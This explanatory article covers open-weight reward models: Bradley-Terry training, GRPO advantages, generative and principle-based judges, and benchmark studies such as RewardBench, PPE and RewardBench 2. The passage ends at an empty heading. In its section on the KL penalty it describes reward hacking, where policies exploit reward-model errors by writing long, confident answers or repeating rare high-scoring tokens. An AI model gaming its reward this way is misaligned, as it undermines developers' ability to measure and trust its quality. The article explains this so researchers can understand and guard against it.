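# Open-weight reward models and the move to generative, principle-based judging

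## What a reward model does and what releasing one makes public

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers use it in post-training, the stage after pretraining that makes a language model useful and well behaved. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and the reward model's scores determine which of the policy's answers training makes more likely.

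Since 2024 several companies have published the weights (the trained parameters) of large, general-purpose reward models. NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in June 2024 and the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM in June 2026. The leading design changed over those two years. The earlier models output only numbers, usually one overall score, though Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave a score for each of five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Many of the newer ones are language models that write out criteria and a judgment, from which a program reads the score.

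### Answers that no rule can check

A program can grade some answers without a learned model, and the rewards it gives are called verifiable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a prompt that asks for a Fibonacci function, the script runs the code and checks the results against known outputs.

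Lambert compares these with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good explanation is clear, accurate and complete, but many different explanations meet that standard, and no reference string can separate them from the bad ones. Poems are harder still. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two quite different ones, neither of which is the correct answer. Much of what people ask of a chatbot also has no single correct answer.

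People can judge such answers, but not fast enough for a training run, which may go through thousands or millions of batches of new text. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model to score the text. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

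The judgments are usually comparisons. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater who does not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer. Each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. If the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the reward model learns only coarse distinctions, but if they are too close to the chosen ones, the labels become noisy and expensive.

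### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model has to turn these comparisons into a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can take any value. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ removes the restriction. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

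$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The $r$ values are the scores. To produce them, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs one number.

Training looks for the parameters that make the human labels most probable. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human's choice:

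$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that a rater would prefer the first answer about 82 times in 100. The loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been about 1.70. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore have more influence on training.

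Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and the same loss. Zhao proves that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, does not change any predicted preference. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean that an answer is good, and an answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on another. For this reason, researchers test a reward model by counting how often it ranks new pairs correctly, or by evaluating the policies trained with it.

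### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With four answers scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, it returns the first. This takes extra compute on every query, since the policy has to generate all four answers.

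Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the answers the reward model scores highest, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The second method is risky with a Bradley-Terry model because it compares scores across prompts, while the model was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

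Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly and uses the low scores as well as the high ones. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers and a reward model scores them. The algorithm then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer is than the rest of its group:

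$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The four answers above have a mean score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.90.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1.39 |

The update makes the tokens of A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely. C's tokens become less likely despite its positive score because that score is below the group's average. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G lowers A's advantage from 1.39 to 1.20.

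The same formula applies to verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five answers to a mathematics problem, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.6, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The group mean estimates how well the policy does on that prompt, so developers don't need to train a second large network to make that estimate, as older algorithms do.

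GRPO suits Bradley-Terry scores because it subtracts the group mean, so a constant added to every score drops out. But it also divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences. If four answers score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34, almost the same range as in the table, although their scores are nearly identical. Small errors in the scores then affect the policy as strongly as real differences. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division, but Lambert notes that this weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two answers in the group succeed.

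Developers also restrain the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. In the standard formulation the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning, $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities for answers have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the restraint. The restraint is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment and has learned from a finite set of comparisons. In reward hacking, a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of answering better. Lambert mentions policies that learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and policies that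 repeat rare tokens that the reward model scores highly. On a training chart, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers, measured some other way, peaks and then declines. Best-of-N has a milder form of the same problem, because a larger N gives more chances to draw an answer that the reward model overrates.

### Two axes of design

The Bradley-Terry reward model is one of several designs. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the reward model DeepSeek-GRM, sorts these designs along two axes.

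Reward models differ in the form of their output and in how they score answers. A scalar model produces only a number. A semi-scalar model produces a written critique and a number, which comes from a separate output layer or from the probability of a particular word. A generative model produces only text, and a program extracts the score from it. Any of these can be pointwise, scoring each answer separately, or pairwise, picking the better of two. All six combinations exist. PairRM is a scalar model that reads two answers and outputs one number whose sign indicates the winner. CLoud is a pointwise semi-scalar model that writes a critique of an answer before it outputs the score. "LLM-as-a-judge" is the common name for prompting an ordinary language model to compare two answers in writing.

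| Output | Scoring | Example | Does repeated sampling help? | Can it rate one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Pointwise | Bradley-Terry model | No | Yes |
| Scalar | Pairwise | PairRM | No | No |
| Semi-scalar | Pointwise | CLoud | A little | Yes |
| Semi-scalar | Pairwise | Probability of the verdict word | A little | No |
| Generative | Pairwise | LLM-as-a-judge | Yes | No |
| Generative | Pointwise | DeepSeek-GRM | Yes | Yes |

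The fourth column concerns inference-time scaling, which means improving a verdict by using more computation on it. A scalar model performs one fixed calculation. If it scores an answer 2.0 once, it will score it 2.0 every time, so averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce the error. A generative model samples its words at random, so one critique may catch a factual mistake that another misses. Four judgments of the same answer might be 7, 4, 7 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and their average of 6 depends less on any one unlucky sample. Averaging helps only if the errors differ between samples. A bias that all the critiques share, such as a preference for long answers, remains no matter how many are averaged. The sampling must also be random, so the many users of LLM-as-a-judge who set the temperature to zero to make ratings more consistent lose this benefit.

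Semi-scalar models fall between scalar and generative ones. Their critiques vary, but Liu and colleagues observe that the scores attached to them vary little, so averaging the scores doesn't help much.

As for the last column, a pairwise model selects one answer from a set. Given only one answer, it can only select that answer, whether it is excellent or useless, so a developer can't use it to decide whether an answer is good enough to keep. It is also awkward to use in GRPO, which requires a score for every answer in a group. A group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, and the developer has to run all or some of these comparisons and convert the wins into scores. Majority voting works for pairwise generative models, but where the format forbids ties, a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

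Generating a written judgment with hundreds of reasoning tokens takes orders of magnitude more computation than producing a single scalar score, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In a training step with 1,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, a scalar model makes 16,000 quick passes, while a generative model that judges each answer separately and takes eight samples per answer writes 128,000 critiques. The extra computation does not always improve accuracy. On RM-Bench, a test with three levels of difficulty, Wu and colleagues found that open generative models did better on the hard cases and scalar models on the easy ones.

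### Principles, rubrics and generalist models

A model that judges in writing can also take written instructions, such as principles. A principle is a plain-language criterion for judging answers, such as "Is the answer truthful?", and either a person or a model can write it. The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a language model compares answers using a fixed list of principles.

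A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for one prompt, and the judge checks each criterion separately. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The softer criteria are engaging language and no irrelevant detail. Another scheme that Lambert quotes gives essential, important and optional criteria weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2. Rubrics bring some of the precision of verifiable rewards to prompts that have no single right answer, though a model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion.

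A generalist reward model is a single model meant to work across subjects, input formats and criteria. Liu and colleagues require it to accept one, two or many answers and to judge accurately in many fields. A pairwise model fails the first requirement because it is built to compare exactly two answers. Whether a model judges accurately across fields has to be tested experimentally.

### The parts of a release

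Announcements often call a reward model "open" without saying which parts are public. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its trained parameters, whether or not the data and training code are also released.

With a reward model's weights, an outsider can score any answers, run best-of-N, train a policy, test the model on new benchmarks, fine-tune it for another field, or search for answers that it overrates. A commercial judge offered through an API allows some of this, but its owner can change or withdraw it, so earlier experiments may no longer be repeatable. Some uses need the parameters themselves. For example, developers who train with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, often start its reward-predicting network from a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Size limits how many people can benefit from a release. At two bytes per parameter, the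 weights of a 550-billion-parameter model take up 1.1 terabytes of memory.

Releasing the preference data lets outsiders see what the reward model learned from, correct errors in the data, and train a different model on it. Liu and colleagues combined internal data with several public collections, including UltraFeedback and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference. They found the labels in part of UltraFeedback poor enough to redo, which they could not have done with only a reward model's weights.

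The training recipe, which covers the code, the settings and the order of the stages, lets other groups repeat the work and find out which steps matter. Wu and colleagues published both code and data for a method that uses 20,000 examples, base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and four GPUs for the reinforcement learning stage, a setup many university groups can afford. A recipe is less useful without its data. Liu and colleagues describe their settings in enough detail for others to copy the method, but others cannot reproduce the model because about 1.07 million of the 1.25 million examples in its first training stage came from in-house collections.

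The licence can permit or forbid commercial use, redistribution of modified weights, and use of the scores to train a competing model. Weights and data often have separate licences, and a reward model built on another company's language model may inherit conditions from that model's licence. A firm can therefore be allowed to download and study a reward model but not to train a product with it.

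## 2024 to mid-2025: The leaderboard race and why its scores fell short

Before 2024, the companies that built the strongest reward models did not release them. Meta reported using more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, but for Llama 3 it reported only a combined 10 million examples for fine-tuning and preference modelling. Outsiders could train on older public collections such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, or on newer ones such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) write in *HelpSteer2* that the older collections were no longer much use for training the best models. They add that GPT-4's labels were a legal risk for companies, because the large model providers' terms forbid using their models' outputs to develop a competitor. The public reward models were also small. Most had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Starling-RM-34B was among the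 largest.

In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, with a public leaderboard. It has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing would get half right. The overall score averages the accuracies in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (a great answer against a merely good one), Safety (whether to refuse a request) and Reasoning (mathematics and code). Developers competed for the top of the leaderboard over the following year. Better scalar models and generative judges have since replaced the models of that period, and harder tests have replaced its scores.

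### HelpSteer2 and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward

NVIDIA released the HelpSteer2 dataset in June 2024 under a licence that permits commercial use. It holds 10,681 prompts with two answers each, about a tenth the size of HH-RLHF. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. The researchers discarded ChatGPT's replies and generated most of the answers with NVIDIA's own models, which avoided licensing problems. They also removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because they did not expect their annotators to be able to judge them.

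About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it when the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped prompts where even these three differed widely. The team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data. Some of this rise came from clearer guidelines, and some came automatically from deleting ratings that disagreed.

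Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is a 340-billion-parameter language model with an added linear layer, like a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the layer has five outputs, one per attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and the human ratings. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the outputs have a fixed scale. A helpfulness score of 4 means a perfectly helpful answer on any prompt, so a developer can compare answers to different prompts or discard answers that score below a threshold.

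Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the five have to be combined. For a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, Wang, Dong and colleagues used

$$\text{reward} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

An answer with the top rating of 4 on all three attributes would score 7.6. A fluent answer with errors, rated 3, 2 and 4, would score 5.35. The researchers chose the weights that best separated the chosen from the rejected answers on RewardBench, so they used the benchmark both to design the reward model and to test it.

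| Language model | Training data | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF | 73.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer, the predecessor | 66.1 |

NVIDIA's model scored 92.0% and ranked first on the leaderboard on 12 June 2024, ahead of ArmoRM, a public model with 8 billion parameters (90.8%), and a private model from Cohere (89.5%). Training data affected the score more than model size did. Replacing the Open Assistant data with HelpSteer2 added 9.7 points to the 70B model, while moving to a language model almost five times as large added 3.2.

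In the first attempt to use these scores for reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a chat model with PPO against the 70B reward model. The chat model's score rose only from 39.6 to 39.9 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test that the team used to measure correctness.

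### The October 2024 leaders

NVIDIA's next model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored 94.1% with about a fifth of the parameters. It came out of a comparison between training on ratings and training on preferences. The HelpSteer2 annotators had rated each answer and also chosen between the two answers to each prompt, marking the better one as slightly better, better or much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these choices and used them to test the two methods on the same prompts and answers. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

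A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model 91.5%. The ordinary loss ignores how strongly the annotators preferred an answer, so the researchers multiplied it by the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

A pair with a much better answer then counts three times as much as a pair with a slightly better one. This raised the Bradley-Terry model to 92.7%, about level with the ratings model. Training on the ratings first and the comparisons second gave 93.7%. The researchers gained the last 0.4 points by extrapolation, extending the second stage's change in the weights further in the same direction.

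They also trained models to write out the annotators' reasons before giving a verdict. This lowered accuracy to 88.1%, from 90.0% for models trained to output only the verdict. The explanations were free-form and covered fewer than 7,000 pairs of answers. The scalar design still scored highest.

NVIDIA used the new reward model to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a chat model that it also released. It used REINFORCE, an older training algorithm than PPO. In this version, the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. Its Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0, above the scores then listed for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PPO with the same reward model reached only 58.6. The researchers warned that the GPT-4 judge was probably weaker than some of the models it was comparing. The average answer also grew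 from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters, although the score rose just as clearly on a second test that corrects for length. The reward model and the policy both started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and later experiments suggest that this may have helped.

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, reached the top of the leaderboard by selecting from existing data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) narrowed 378,000 public preference pairs to about 82,000, published the selection, and trained two models on it, with 27 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from Magpie, a synthetic collection in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and scores from ArmoRM, an older reward model, determined which answer was labeled as preferred. The team took the top 30% of Magpie's mathematics and coding pairs by ArmoRM score and 10% of the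 rest. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8B Llama above those from 70B versions, which the team attributed to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected by subtracting 0.1 from the 8B Llama's scores. Only 17% of the final pairs have human labels, so the new models learned largely from ArmoRM's judgments.

Skywork and NVIDIA each reported first place in October 2024. In NVIDIA's comparison, the 27B Skywork model scored 93.8%, 0.3 points behind NVIDIA's own model. If every item counted equally, that gap would be about nine of the 2,985 items, a difference that chance could easily produce.

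### Overlap between training data and benchmark

Both leaders had trained on some prompts that resembled RewardBench items. Some overlap was likely, because RewardBench draws on older public tests and HelpSteer2 on publicly shared conversations. After Wang, Bukharin and colleagues submitted their paper, a RewardBench maintainer told them that 42 of their prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a benchmark prompt. Many of these matches were stock openings such as "I want you to act as a novelist", followed by different requests. The researchers removed all 42 prompts and retrained the model that had scored 93.7%. It then scored 93.3%, so overlap explains little of that model's result. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reported contaminated prompts in their first collection and released a cleaned version, v0.2, with new models trained on it.

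A reward model could gain an advantage from sharing a benchmark's labeller as well as its prompts, and removing duplicate prompts would not remove that advantage. The 27B Skywork model beat NVIDIA's by 5.7 points on Chat-Hard, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues split that category by who had labelled it. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the pairs labelled by humans, but Skywork led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data includes OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 pairs with GPT-4 labels, so its model may have learned GPT-4's preferences. This explanation comes from a competitor, and nobody retrained the Skywork model without those pairs to check it, but the pattern fits.

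### PPE and the missing link to training results

Developers assumed that a higher benchmark score meant a better training signal, because a reward model that ranks more pairs correctly should push the policy in the right direction more often. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* took a score of 94.1% to mean that the model can identify the answers people prefer 94.1% of the time. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score.

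They also had some direct evidence for the assumption. PPO with the 94.1% model raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6, while PPO with the older 88.8% model lowered it to 49.3. But this compares only two reward models, which differed in language model and training method as well as accuracy.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested the assumption on a larger scale. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to train the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For every prompt, the researchers paired each reward model's highest-scoring answer with one drawn at random from its ranking, using the same random ranks for all nine models. They then trained the policy on these pairs with Direct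 Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one and does not generate new answers during training.

The researchers put the nine resulting chat models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on these models and three unmodified Llama models. The 95% interval around each score extends 8 to 10 points in either direction.

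| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Change from the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 |
| None (the original policy) | 1178 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
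| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

Training with either Skywork model or Nemotron-4-340B-Reward produced no measurable improvement. Their intervals overlap the original policy's, so the votes don't show that these reward models did harm. The top and bottom of the table are 44 points apart, which means people would prefer the Athene-trained model to the lowest-ranked one in about 56% of direct comparisons. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench and Arena scores among these nine models.

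That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all nine models came from the upper part of the leaderboard, where scores differ little, and with nine points a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in size to be distinguishable from chance. It is safer to conclude only that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score did not predict a better chat model. Four of the study's nine authors had also worked on Athene, whose reward models came first, though the voters could not see which model was which. The experiment covered only one policy and one training method, and the authors caution that an online algorithm such as PPO might need different qualities in a reward model.

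Their replacement benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have checkable solutions. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same language model, so a reward model has to find the correct ones among many similar answers. These tests were much harder. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward picked the correct one 61% of the time and the 27B Skywork model did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

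Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena results better than more elaborate measures. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted those results even better, possibly because a policy in training can exploit any weak area. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores, but they found it by comparing many combinations of measures and subjects on the same nine models. The correlation would probably be lower for a new set of models.

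### RewardBench 2 and the policy's lineage

In June 2025 the Allen Institute published its own successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%. The sixth category, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one correct answer over another, such as red over green.

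Scores were about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark. The 27B Skywork model that had led RewardBench got 75.8%, and its v0.2 version, trained on cleaned data, got 75.3%. An 8B successor from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reached 84.1%. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the original test.

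The researchers then checked whether a reward model's score on the new benchmark predicts how useful it is in practice. For best-of-N, a fairly weak chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest, and the researchers graded the selected answers. They chose a weak chat model because a strong one gives too many correct answers for the selection to matter. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

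For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO to train the same chat model against each of 17 reward models, then averaged its scores on nine tests. Its average before this training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu pairs or both sets | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, poor by design | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
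| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark does identify very bad reward models. The worst one, trained on reversed preferences, lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Above a benchmark score of about 50, though, higher accuracy made little difference. The nine models in the first row span 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2.

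The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy. In the published scores for all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results is about 0.72. Excluding the three deliberately poor models changes it to about −0.72. Because the correlation depends so much on which models are included, a single coefficient is of little use here.

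Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to lineage. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but different teams post-trained them on different data. That difference between reward model and policy was enough to cancel the advantage in accuracy. Prompts also mattered, but less. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork's pairs did worse in PPO on Tulu's prompts. The gap persisted when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Scores on RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench likewise predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

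This evidence comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. A shared lineage also doesn't guarantee success. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the smaller Skywork model and the policy both came from the Llama 3.1 8B family, and training still brought no gain, though that experiment used DPO.

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use reinforcement learning to copy a winning model's training recipe rather than use its checkpoint (the trained weights). A developer would train a new reward model, starting from a copy of their own policy and using the winner's preference data and training settings, preferably with prompts like those planned for reinforcement learning. Two of the 17 reward models show what this can gain. They had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but started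 from different models.

| Starting model | RewardBench 2 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy itself | 67.9 | 60.4 |

The second reward model scored five points lower on the benchmark, but it produced a policy that was six points better. The advice does not apply to best-of-N sampling, for which a developer can download the model with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, a release that includes the preference data is more useful than one with only the weights. Malik and colleagues could compare the two reward models because Skywork had published its preference pairs.

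### Accurate scores that barely differ

A theoretical result from March 2025 helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N so much better than reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how fast a policy improves, and showed that the speed depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. Accuracy counts only the order of the scores. Their measure is the reward variance for a prompt $x$, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers that the policy $\pi$ tends to write:

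$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

A policy might write three answers equally often, where A is better than B and B is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is a perfect ranking with a variance of about 0.00007. A second model scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which reverses B and C but has a variance of about 0.13. Best-of-N selects A under both models, regardless of the size of A's lead. In reinforcement learning, the update to A is proportional to its score minus the average score. That difference is 0.01 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, so the less accurate model initially pushes the policy towards A fifty times as hard.

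Multiplying the first model's scores by fifty would fix this example, but it would not help with a model that gives nearly equal scores to the policy's likely answers and widely spread scores to answers the policy almost never produces. Razin and colleagues normalised all the reward models in their experiments to rule out differences of scale.

Their first theorem gives a lower limit on the training time. The time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

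$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this limit is ten times higher. The limit applies both to the reward model's own scores and to the true reward, meaning what people actually want. When the variance is low, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly during training. A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost entirely inaccurate one under which it is fast. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer much higher than everything else, even if it ranks the rest badly.

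The second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and the whole analysis assumes exact gradients, so the researchers also ran experiments with real language models. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. One of these was the true reward with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order.

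| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, though the squeezed model has a large influence on the second figure. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

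Accuracy became more important as training went on. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall because of reward hacking. High variance makes the policy move quickly, even in the wrong direction.

Variance also depends on the policy, because different policies write different answers. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from one policy to another, and it was not always the most accurate one. The lowest-scoring of the four had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce comparable gains in the true reward. The results may also explain part of the lineage effect in RewardBench 2, since a reward model built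 on another team's chat model may not separate the answers that a given policy tends to write. A developer can check for this before training by sampling answers from the policy and looking at how widely a candidate reward model spreads its scores and whether it ranks the answers correctly.

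## May 2025 to 2026: Reward models trained to reason before they score

A generative reward model such as DeepSeek-GRM can write many short judgments and combine them by voting, but voting helps little when each judgment is too short to determine which answer is better. If two solutions to a geometry problem arrive at 315 and 363, a 200-token critique can comment on their clarity, but the judge has to work through the problem to know which number is right. In May 2025, several groups published judges trained to use their computation on one long chain of reasoning instead, in which they solve the problem, recheck doubtful steps and compare the answers before giving a verdict.

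### A preference label as a known answer

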